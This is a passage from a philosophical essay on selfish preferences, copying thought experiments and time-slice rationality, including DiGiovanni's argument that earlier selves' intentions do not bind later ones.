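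Some of Dai's readers found selfishness less mysterious than he did. One said that we feel only our own pleasures and pains, so it is natural to care mainly about them. Dai replied that this was the first design and had the problems he had already described. Another pointed out that if agents start with random preferences, those that promote their own survival will tend to outlast the rest. Dai accepted this, but he was asking how evolution had built selfishness into the way we decide, and whether we should keep it.

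A more direct challenge is that caring about one particular individual can be stable. If an agent wants a certain person to do well, and goes on wanting this whatever it observes, it has no reason to modify itself. It doesn't need a detailed description of that person. One reader compared the self to a memory address, a short number that picks out a whole file as long as it is used on the same computer.

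If we copy the number to a second computer, it refers to a different file there. Similarly, if Anna's values favor "the person these values are in", copying her gives the two women different goals. The two women share a goal only if their values refer to the same individual, such as the original Anna, in both rooms.

With that preference and a button in each room, the evening Anna and both of the morning women agree that the original should take £1 and the duplicate should refrain. Their beliefs still need a center, although their values no longer do. If there are no signs in the rooms, a woman who thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate values taking at ½ × £1 − ½ × £3, or −£1, and refrains. This preference is stable, but it is a strange sort of selfishness, since the duplicate gives up £1 to spare somebody else a loss.

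Another reply accepts that Anna wants to control her later selves but denies that they have any obligation to her. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni starts from Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats the same person at different times as different decision-makers. An earlier self's plans are relevant to a later self only as another agent's plans would be. *Aggregating utility across time* similarly recommends treating one's future self like a different agent, and so regarding one's later choices as part of the circumstances in which one chooses now.

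If Anna can bind her successors, DiGiovanni agrees that she should, and he allows that she might reasonably talk herself into a different view of rationality in advance. But forming an intention doesn't bind anyone, just as approving of a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. If Anna hasn't bound her successors, the woman who finds the button isn't making a mistake when she presses it, because she and Anna are two decision-makers with different aims, though Anna dislikes the result.

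DiGiovanni usually considers earlier and later selves who mostly share their values but differ in what they know. His case is even easier to make about selfish copies, who don't share their values at all. Anyone who holds the opposite view needs to explain why Anna's concern for both women should have authority over a woman who no longer has that concern. When there are two buttons, one reason is that both women would be richer if they had kept the concern, but when there is only one, keeping the concern would make the woman with the button poorer.

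He also objects to appeals to what an earlier self would have wanted when no earlier self existed. Anna had an evening to sign contracts or change her values, but the people created by the incubator had no earlier time to do either. If they find themselves selfish, Dai's argument about self-modification gives them no reason to regret it unless they expect someone to copy them again.
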